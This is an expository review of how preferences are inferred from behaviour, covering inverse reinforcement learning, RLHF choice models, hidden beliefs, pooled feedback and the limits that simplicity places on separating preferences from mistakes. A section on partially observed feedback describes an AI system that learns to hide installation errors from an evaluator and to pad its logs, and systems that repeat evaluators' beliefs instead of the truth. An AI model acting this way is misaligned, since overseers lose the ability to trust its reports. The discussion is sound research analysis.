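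Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split from data instead. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method, trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from a program's imitation. The classifier has two parts, one meant to be the reward and the other the potential. Kang finds that even perfect training recovers only the person's choice probabilities. Recovering the reward from them requires further conditions, including that rewards depend only on the state and that the outcome of each action is certain. These conditions hold in some simulations but rarely in real life.

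More varied evidence is a better solution. Cao and colleagues prove that two records of behaviour can determine the reward function up to a constant if the same rewards produced both records under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the table's example, an observer who sees choices at discount factors of both 0.9 and 0.5 can detect the extra rewards for joining and cancelling, because those rewards must affect the choices in one of the records.

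*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two choosers differ enough, which an observer can run before seeing any behaviour. With n states, there are 2n unknowns, the value of each state to each chooser. The records give linear equations for these values, and the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix of equations has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated examples with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the test requires. The gym example also meets this condition if the two discount factors differ.

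Such records may be hard to find. An observer can't simply ask people to change their discount factors, and two people who differ in patience may well differ in their rewards too. It is easier to find one person whose circumstances change, as when Ana's gym makes cancelling harder or starts a lottery. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person adapt to such a change, which works if the person's rewards stay the same. The two environments must also differ substantially, or small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the inferred rewards.

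Some rewards can't be inferred however many records the observer has. Ana can't change the weather, so adding 5 to her reward for every rainy day would not affect any of her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is true of anything that changes independently of what the chooser does, such as the stock market. The observer may not need these rewards. In a simulated grid with changing winds, observing four choosers who faced different wind patterns was enough to work out the best behaviour under a new pattern, though not the rewards themselves. But an assistant helping Ana decide which city to move to would need to know how she feels about rain, and it can't learn that from her behaviour in one city.

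All these results require the observer to know how the person discounts the future, and people may not do it at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) constructs pairs of reward functions that predict the same behaviour under one way of discounting but different behaviour under another. The earlier results also assume the Luce rule or something close to it, and Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow this idealized model. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices, so an observer who only wants those predictions doesn't need to know which reward function is correct.

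### Comparing stretches of behaviour

An observer can show people two clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching what they do. Developers of AI systems do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then train the system to earn high rewards. They usually assume that people follow the Luce rule and that a clip's utility is the sum of its rewards.

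Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think people judge clips differently. They propose that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = best total available from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total available from the end)

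Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step and is five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so on the usual assumption people should choose each clip equally often. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If β is 1, people who choose by regret will pick the first clip about 98% of the time.

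An observer who wrongly assumes that people don't look ahead like this will mistake means for ends. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key. The fitted reward function rewarded being up the ladder, and the trained system climbed to the top and stayed there.

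Van Roy also shows that a small error of this kind can lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the system can reach it only through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and must then wait about 100 steps before trying again. Going for the goal each time gives an average reward of roughly 10 per step. If the fitted reward function assigns the stepping stone 50, a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying there appears to give 50 per step, far more than going for the goal. The system therefore stays there and actually receives −1 per step, the worst result possible. Van Roy's remedy is to add the value of the final state to each clip's score, so that the score reflects what a stepping stone leads to.

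Knox and colleagues also prove that if people compare clips by regret, an observer who knows this and has unlimited data can always find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. This isn't guaranteed if people compare clips by summed reward. Suppose a safe road earns 0, and a risky road has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some prize. Without noise, people who go by summed reward will rank winning above the safe road and the safe road above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, even though the risky road is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

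Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher sum, but it can change the best plan in a task that can end early. In the delivery task, it turns a loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1 per step, so the best plan is never to arrive. Amin and Singh could treat such shifts as harmless because the tasks they consider never end. If each clip is a single step, as is usual when training language models, the discount factor can't be inferred from summed reward.

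These proofs show what an observer could learn if people compared clips in a given way. To find out how people do compare them, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars so that the true reward function was known, and then showed them pairs of clips. After removing people who had clearly misunderstood the game, such as those who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They fitted the scale of the rewards separately for each model to avoid the noise confound. Regret predicted the comparisons better, though not very well, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%.

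The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With about 90 comparisons or fewer, the reward functions fitted with regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with summed reward. With about 180 or more, both always did, although those fitted with regret usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model. Without them, that model led to worse driving than choosing at random.

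This is one simple game, and its players had just learned what everything was worth. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour when they see it, which will be less true in tasks they don't understand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes changing the people instead of the model, using training and question formats that lead them to compare clips the way the observer assumes. If that works, the observer knows more about the choice rule behind those answers, but not about how the same people choose without that training.

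## Beliefs and circumstances the observer does not see

Suppose the café adds a curry. Eating it would be worth 10 to Ana, but it may contain something she is allergic to, and she never orders it. If she thinks the allergen is there with probability p, and a reaction would cost her H, then the curry is worth 10 − p × H to her. She turns it down when this is below zero, which means that

H > 10 / p

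She must rate the harm above 1,000 if she believes the risk is 1%, but only above 20 if she believes it is 50%. Her log is the same either way. The assistant could learn more by watching her choose between the curry and other dishes, but those choices would reveal only the product of risk and harm, p × H, much as her choices between pasta and salad revealed only the product of the noise parameter and the utility difference.

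An assistant that keeps avoiding the curry doesn't need to separate Ana's belief about the risk from her rating of the harm, unless it knows more about the risk than she does. Suppose the kitchen tests the curry and finds that the risk is 5%. If Ana believed the risk was 1% and rates the harm at 1,500, the expected harm is 75, and she should still avoid the curry. If she believed the risk was 50% and rates the harm at 30, the expected harm is 1.5, and she would want to order it.

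### Utilities that depend on the state of the world

The same problem comes up throughout the theory of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, a person gives each possible state of the world a probability, and values an option by

expected utility = sum over states of [probability of the state × utility of the option in that state]

Utility is state-dependent if the same thing can be worth more in one state than in another. An observer who allows for this can multiply all the utilities in one state by any positive number and divide that state's probability by the same number. Every choice stays the same because the product of probability and utility doesn't change. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't affect choices either, because it scales every option's expected utility equally. So any beliefs that give every state some chance will fit the person's choices if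 the observer picks the right utilities to go with them.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a disease. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and she would value extra money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. Suppose a euro would be worth three times as much to her then. A bet that pays €3 if he recovers and costs €1 if he doesn't is worth 0.1 × 3 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so she is indifferent to it. An observer who assumes that a euro is always worth the same to her will conclude that she gives him a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.

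That observer would predict all her small bets correctly and still be wrong about what she believes. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, points out that finding state-independent utilities that fit someone's choices does not show that their utilities really are state-independent. Leonard Savage, who founded much of this theory, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious", but was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

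Some theorists reply that the problem doesn't matter, because every version predicts the same bets. Tsakas answers that people often want to know beliefs for other purposes, such as when an investor asks an expert about house prices. This answer also applies to preferences, because an assistant that knows the real risk of the curry has to combine it with Ana's real utilities, and many utilities fit her choices.

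Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the woman has no stake. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs. Suppose they imply that she would put the chance of a placebo at 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he didn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average 50%, so she must give him a 20% chance of recovering in the trial. By Bayes' rule, his chance of recovering on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 10%, which is what she believed before the trial came up. Once her belief is known, her ordinary bets determine her utilities as well.

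The method can use a doctor's prediction instead of a real drug trial, if the woman knows there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan. But someone has to ask her the questions, and the basic version assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) separates belief from utility by using what a person would prefer supposing that some event had happened. An assistant that has only Ana's log can't use either approach.

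### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

If the observer does know what the person believes, the person's uncertainty makes their preferences easier to infer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who doesn't need it or by not treating someone who does. Inverse decision theory is the attempt to infer from the doctor's decisions how she trades off these two errors.

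Only the ratio of the two losses affects the doctor's decisions, so we can choose units in which they add up to 1. We write c for the loss from an unneeded treatment and 1 − c for the loss from a missed heart attack. If a patient is having a heart attack with probability q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is at least as good exactly when q ≥ c, so the observer can find c from the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor sends home patients with a 9% risk and treats those with an 11% risk, c is about 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack about nine times as bad as an unneeded treatment.

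The observer can find this threshold only if some patients have risks just above and just below it. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then d is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 3,689. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

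If the doctor were always certain of the diagnosis, no number of decisions would be enough to work out c, because she would treat everyone who was having a heart attack and send everyone else home whatever its value. Similarly, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test. But people may disagree about a traveller who has symptoms and no test result, and their decisions show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement. These decisions are choices between gambles, like the gamble that measured how much Ana likes pasta.

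The same formula applies when the doctor ignores some information, as long as she makes the best use of the rest and the observer knows what she considers. If she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, for example, the observer calculates the patients' risks from those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know what information she ignores, it needs a further technical condition and many more decisions, with the number growing as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

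All these results assume that the doctor and the observer both know how likely a heart attack is, given what the doctor sees. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice, and suggest estimating the probabilities from data. But the doctor acts on the risks she believes in, which may differ from the true risks estimated from medical records. Suppose her c is 0.1 and she thinks every risk near her threshold is twice what it is. She will start treating at a true risk of 5%, and the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, when she considers it nine times as bad.

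This also affects one use they propose, checking whether a doctor applies different thresholds to patients with and without insurance. A different threshold might mean that she cares less about one group or misjudges that group's risk. An observer can treat false beliefs as one kind of mistake, but it still has to find out what those beliefs are.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

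In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people often judge an AI system's behaviour without seeing all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees some observations and forms beliefs about what happened. She then compares two pieces of behaviour by the Luce rule, applied to the total reward she expects from each given those beliefs. The usual training method assumes she saw everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to her and trains the system to behave in ways that look good to her.

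In one of their examples, the system installs software and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the system can hide error messages. The log is blank if the system skipped the installation or hid the error. Suppose the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a failed installation with the error shown at −5, and a failed installation with the error hidden at −6. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that a blank log means a hidden error, she values a blank log at −0.6. When an installation fails, the system therefore gets a better score by hiding the error than by showing it, although she considers a hidden error the worst of the three outcomes.

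The apparent value of any behaviour is

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best available one but is actually worse, her errors must favour it by more than the value lost, as *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) also notes. Either she overestimates it more than she would the best behaviour, or she underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, and the hidden errors are an example. They call the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to avoid looking bad. For instance, a log might normally show nothing when an installation succeeds. If the evaluator then suspects that the system skipped the job, the system will learn to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare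 this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that the system will show at least one of these failures if its best behaviour according to the feedback is not truly best and the truly best behaviour is not best according to the feedback. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, but not that the system intends to mislead anyone. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result about answering questions. If an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, any capable enough system will end up saying what the evaluator believes instead of what is true.

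An observer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can infer her values more accurately, but sometimes still can't determine them. Suppose two outcomes produce the same log, and she thinks the first has an 80% chance and the second 20%. If the observer learns from her feedback that the log is worth 5 to her, both outcomes could be worth 5, or the first could be worth 0 and the second 25. In general, Lang and colleagues prove that her feedback leaves undetermined a constant, which is harmless, and any change to the values that averages out to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. This second ambiguity disappears if no possible reward function would produce such a change.

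The ambiguity disappears in the example with the long logs but remains in the example with the hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors. The evaluator's feedback reveals only the average value of those two cases, so a reward function that puts an enormous value on succeeding with errors hidden would fit all her feedback. This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which never changes the best behaviour.

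Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. The usual method led to the wrong behaviour in all four, and a method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was ambiguous according to their theory. They also prove that without such ambiguity, a small enough error about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

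Nobody has detailed beliefs about everything an AI system might have done, though. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features and judge behaviour by adding up the values of its features. They mention a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An observer who knew what the evaluators believed could interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

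For this to work in general, the evaluators' beliefs have to vary enough. Suppose they always think a program is secure if it runs and insecure if it doesn't. From their feedback, the observer can learn only how much they value running and being secure together. To separate the two values, the observer needs cases in which they think a program has one feature without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluators believed they saw.

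An observer that doesn't know the evaluators' beliefs exactly can use a broader model of them, as long as this model can represent any values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

### Pooling people who disagree

Sometimes the observer doesn't know whose preferences it is seeing. AI developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the fitted function, such as who is answering or what they were asked to look for. They prove that if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, fitting the Luce rule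 to pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others.

Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. To get each option's score, add up the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two:

- A scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B scores 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
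- C scores 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

The pooled ranking is B, A, C, which nobody holds. It puts B above A, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the general result. When the fit is as good as possible, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Under the Luce rule, an option with higher utility also has more predicted wins, so the utilities must follow the Borda scores. In this example, the fitted utilities are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, and they give these predictions:

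| Comparison | Actual share choosing the first | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

B may still be the best choice for the group, since it is everyone's first or second choice, but that depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. Then B has an average utility of 0.94 and A has 0.6. If the majority instead values B at only 0.1 and the minority values A at 0.8, A averages 0.92 and B 0.46. People could give the same answers to every comparison in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much of it there is. The Borda ranking does match average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

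"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The pooled feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a small annoyance, but some low-income users may not find out how they could afford college.

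The pooled ranking also depends on which other options people compared. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. If the AI system that generated the options had produced four nearly identical versions of A, each version would score 2.7 and B would score 2.6, counting a comparison between two versions as an even split. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two options must be to count as duplicates. Many developers also replace people's answers with the majority's answer before fitting, which produces the Copeland ranking. This ranking orders options by how many others they beat by majority vote. Here it matches the majority's own ranking of A, B, C, so a seemingly routine step in preparing the data can change which option wins.

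Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. In the worst case, the ratio between the best achievable average utility and what the usual methods achieve grows at least in proportion to β. So the loss can be greater when people choose more carefully, because very careful choices reveal the order of someone's preferences but little about their strength. Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly with the pairwise comparisons, has a worst-case ratio about half as large, and no method using the same data can achieve a lower one.

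Developers can at least check for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The drop shows that some context is missing but doesn't identify it.

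An even split between two responses might mean that nobody cares, or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines what an observer loses by forcing everyone to pick one of the two, since a forced choice records people with no strict preference as if they had one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one can be enough to tell an indifferent population from a divided one.

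How long people take to answer is also evidence about their preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference leads to a quick choice. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average strength of preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once.

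They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Their estimates were closer to the average of the individuals' preferences than estimates from choices alone were. The similarity scores were about 0.998 and 0.993 to 0.994, respectively, where 1 is perfect. The improvement is small because the estimates from choices alone were already close on these data. The shared threshold is a strong assumption, since an observer could mistake a cautious person for one who hardly cares.

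### When people choose what they judge

Pooling causes a further problem when people write the questions whose answers they judge. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask a chatbot more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A reward function fitted to their choices may score technical answers higher for every specialised medical question, including one from a worried patient. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both which answers people see and which they prefer.

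Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take from causal inference three conditions that are enough for an observer to predict what people would choose in comparisons they never saw:

- The recorded answer is the one the person would give to that comparison.
- Nothing unrecorded affects both which comparison a person sees and what they prefer.
- Every combination of question and answers has some chance of coming up.

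Text can't realistically meet the last condition, because almost no possible text will ever appear in the data. They therefore replace it with a condition on features, such as topic, length and tone. Every combination of features must have some chance of appearing, and the features must capture everything about the text that people care about.

They tested what happens without this overlap, using the same helpfulness and harmlessness data and synthetic labels for how each group would have judged the other group's prompts. When each group had rated only its own kind of prompt, the fitted models predicted its preferences on the other kind with just under 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the models were given each rater's objective. Accuracy improved as more raters judged both kinds of prompt. Training a model to ignore clues about the kind of prompt also improved accuracy,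 but not when there was no overlap at all.

Features of the answers can also overlap too little, meaning that few answers are high on one feature and low on another. In another experiment, the reward depended on how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. The researchers tested the fitted models on comparisons between answers where the more truthful ones tended to follow instructions less well. Models trained on data where the two features were uncorrelated got 64.5% of these comparisons right, while models trained on data with a correlation of 0.9 got 57.8%. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset, which developers use to train real systems.

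Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest assigning prompts to people at random, asking them to explain their choices, and recording more about their background. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) adds sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Random assignment is the most reliable remedy for this kind of confounding, but it makes people judge answers to questions they would never have asked. A patient rating an answer to a cardiologist's question may not be able to tell whether it is right, in which case the observer needs to know what the patient believed about the answer.

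## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Even an assistant that knows everything Ana believes about the dishes still needs the right choice rule. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and an assistant that allows for them has to use the same log to infer both what Ana prefers and how she goes wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't determine both. Their term for the choice rule is a planner, a function that turns a reward function into behaviour, with all of the person's biases built in:

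behaviour = planner(reward function)

The observer sees a person's behaviour and has to work out both the planner and the reward function behind it. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if together they produce it.

Suppose Ana now orders the burger every day, whatever else is on the menu. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What the assistant should order |
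|---|---|---|---|
| She likes burgers and chooses well | Burger 1, other dishes −1 | Take the highest reward | The burger |
| She dislikes burgers and chooses perversely | Burger −1, other dishes 1 | Take the lowest reward | Anything else |
| She has no preference and follows a habit | Every dish 0 | Take the burger, whatever the rewards | It doesn't matter |

More data would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation, so it would learn nothing by watching her longer. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities that Amin and Singh studied, which an observer could remove by changing what Ana's actions lead to. Asking her wouldn't help either, unless the observer assumes something about her answers. Saying "I love burgers" is just more behaviour, and a thoroughly perverse person would say it about food she hates.

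### Any preferences fit any behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour, which is enough to prove the claim. So even a complete record of what Ana would do cannot rule out any reward function. A proof like this, that no method of learning works without assumptions, is called a no-free-lunch result. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's point that nobody can work out what ought to be the case just from what is the case.

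An assistant that knows nothing about Ana's rewards might at least try to play safe. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 how little this can achieve. Regret is again how far a choice falls short of the best available. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which

its regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible for any behaviour and any reward function

Suppose the café has only burgers and salads, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which happens when the assistant orders a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. With these rewards, if the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever dish she likes. If it favours one dish, its expected regret is above 1 if she likes the other. So it can't guarantee an expected regret below 1, which is half the largest possible regret.

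The bound describes the worst case, so it matters less to an assistant that has some reason to think Ana probably likes what she orders. But that reason has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not rule out the perverse Ana.

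They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit Ana's behaviour perfectly but tell the observer nothing useful about what she wants:

- Ana is indifferent to everything, and her planner just produces what she does in each situation.
- Ana gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she takes the highest immediate reward.
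- Ana gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she takes the lowest immediate reward.

An assistant that concluded a person was indifferent to what happens would see no reason to help her. If it thought she was rewarded for whatever she does, it would conclude that she never makes mistakes, and if it thought she was punished for whatever she does, it would conclude that everything she does is a mistake.

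Each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for any compatible pair into a program for Ana's behaviour. Adding another short instruction turns that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For example, "reward 1 for this behaviour and 0 for anything else" takes very little code once the behaviour is in the program.

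Each of the other pairs also has an opposite that is about as simple. If we reverse the sign of all Ana's rewards and give her a planner that first reverses it back, her behaviour stays the same. So whatever the right account of Ana is, there is a similarly complex one in which she wants the opposite.

Both proofs depend on using a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs a very long program, and then the simplest pair would be the true one. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed test for which languages are reasonable.

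The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour, but they don't show that the true pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and give informal reasons. A pair that matched human judgement would have to specify how biased the person is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and may change their minds if asked the questions in a different order. And nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, despite thousands of years of thinking about human rationality.

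These reasons show that the true pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Ana's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe it could be to describe her tastes and her mistakes. In that case the degenerate pairs, which have to include a description of her behaviour, would be slightly longer than the true pair, and an observer who always chose the simplest pair would infer her tastes and mistakes correctly.

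I would not want an assistant to rely on this, though, because the opposite pair is always nearly as simple. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If two changes of sign add ten bits, Ana is about a thousand times more likely to want what she seems to want than the reverse. But a program that minimizes a list of numbers need not be longer than one that maximizes it, and whether the numbers stand for liking or disliking is a matter of interpretation, so the odds would depend on the choice of programming language rather than on evidence about Ana.

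Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude an indifferent Ana, because a planner that ignores its rewards takes no longer to run than a program that produces her behaviour directly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of them is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures in which she is indifferent in some situations and rewarded for her own behaviour in the rest.

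### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. *Humans interpreting humans* gives examples that almost everyone would accept without evidence from a brain scan: someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because each concerns which preferences are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. According to *Humans interpreting humans*, people share them because they judge each other with much the same mental machinery they use to judge themselves.

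An AI system could use these judgements by treating what one person thinks another prefers as evidence of what the other does prefer. That would rule out the perverse Ana, since none of her colleagues would think she hates burgers. But treating the judgements as evidence is itself a normative assumption. People who share the same mental machinery for judging others would agree even where it misleads them all. People also don't always agree. In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour.

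Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think a complete list of the assumptions needed to separate preferences from mistakes would be prohibitively complex to write by hand. Some assumptions are about reading other people, such as how to interpret shouting. Others settle conflicts within a person, such as a rule that moral values count for more than tastes. Others describe how a person would like their preferences to be corrected, perhaps by removing unconscious prejudices, or extend their preferences to situations they have never met. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them, and they warn that the system is acting on the wrong preferences until this process is finished. Programmers may also add assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious"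 errors in the data.

### Looking inside the chooser

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so evidence about how someone reaches a choice may show more about what they want than the choice does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and infer from his confidence that he will probably win.

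Now suppose we could read the program Alice follows. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both lead to the same action here, but it seems clear that Alice wants money if she follows the first program and wants Bob if she follows the second.

Evidence like this can narrow the set of pairs, and on the view that preferences are states of mind, it is the right kind of evidence to look for. But it works in the example only because we know that one variable stands for Alice's chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain. If a neuroscientist found a signal that rose whenever Ana saw a burger and always came before she ordered one, they would still have to decide whether it was a signal of liking, dread or habit. They could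 check whether the signal also appears when she smiles or asks for more, but then they would be relying on what smiles usually mean. So evidence about the process adds facts that behaviour leaves out, but turning those facts into preferences still takes a normative assumption.

### Rankings from choices that never conflict

Economists face a practical version of this problem. People are much more likely to join a pension plan if their employer enrols them by default, so their choices conflict. A government that wants to give them what they prefer has to decide which choices to go by. Behavioural welfare economics studies such decisions.

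In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rely on the choices that don't conflict. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the default, the order of the options or the time of the choice. In the earlier cycle, Ana chooses salad over pasta, pasta over the burger and the burger over salad, but she chooses salad when all three are available. She never chooses pasta when salad is available, or the burger when pasta is available, so salad ranks above pasta and pasta above the burger. Salad and the burger remain unranked against each other because she has chosen each when the other was available.

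The resulting ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never contains a cycle. If it did, the person could face a menu of all the options in the cycle. Whatever she chose, the menu would also contain the option ranked just above it, and by definition she never chooses the lower option when the higher one is available. This argument assumes that every finite menu comes up in some form. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their ranking includes every comparison made by any other ranking that respects every choice.

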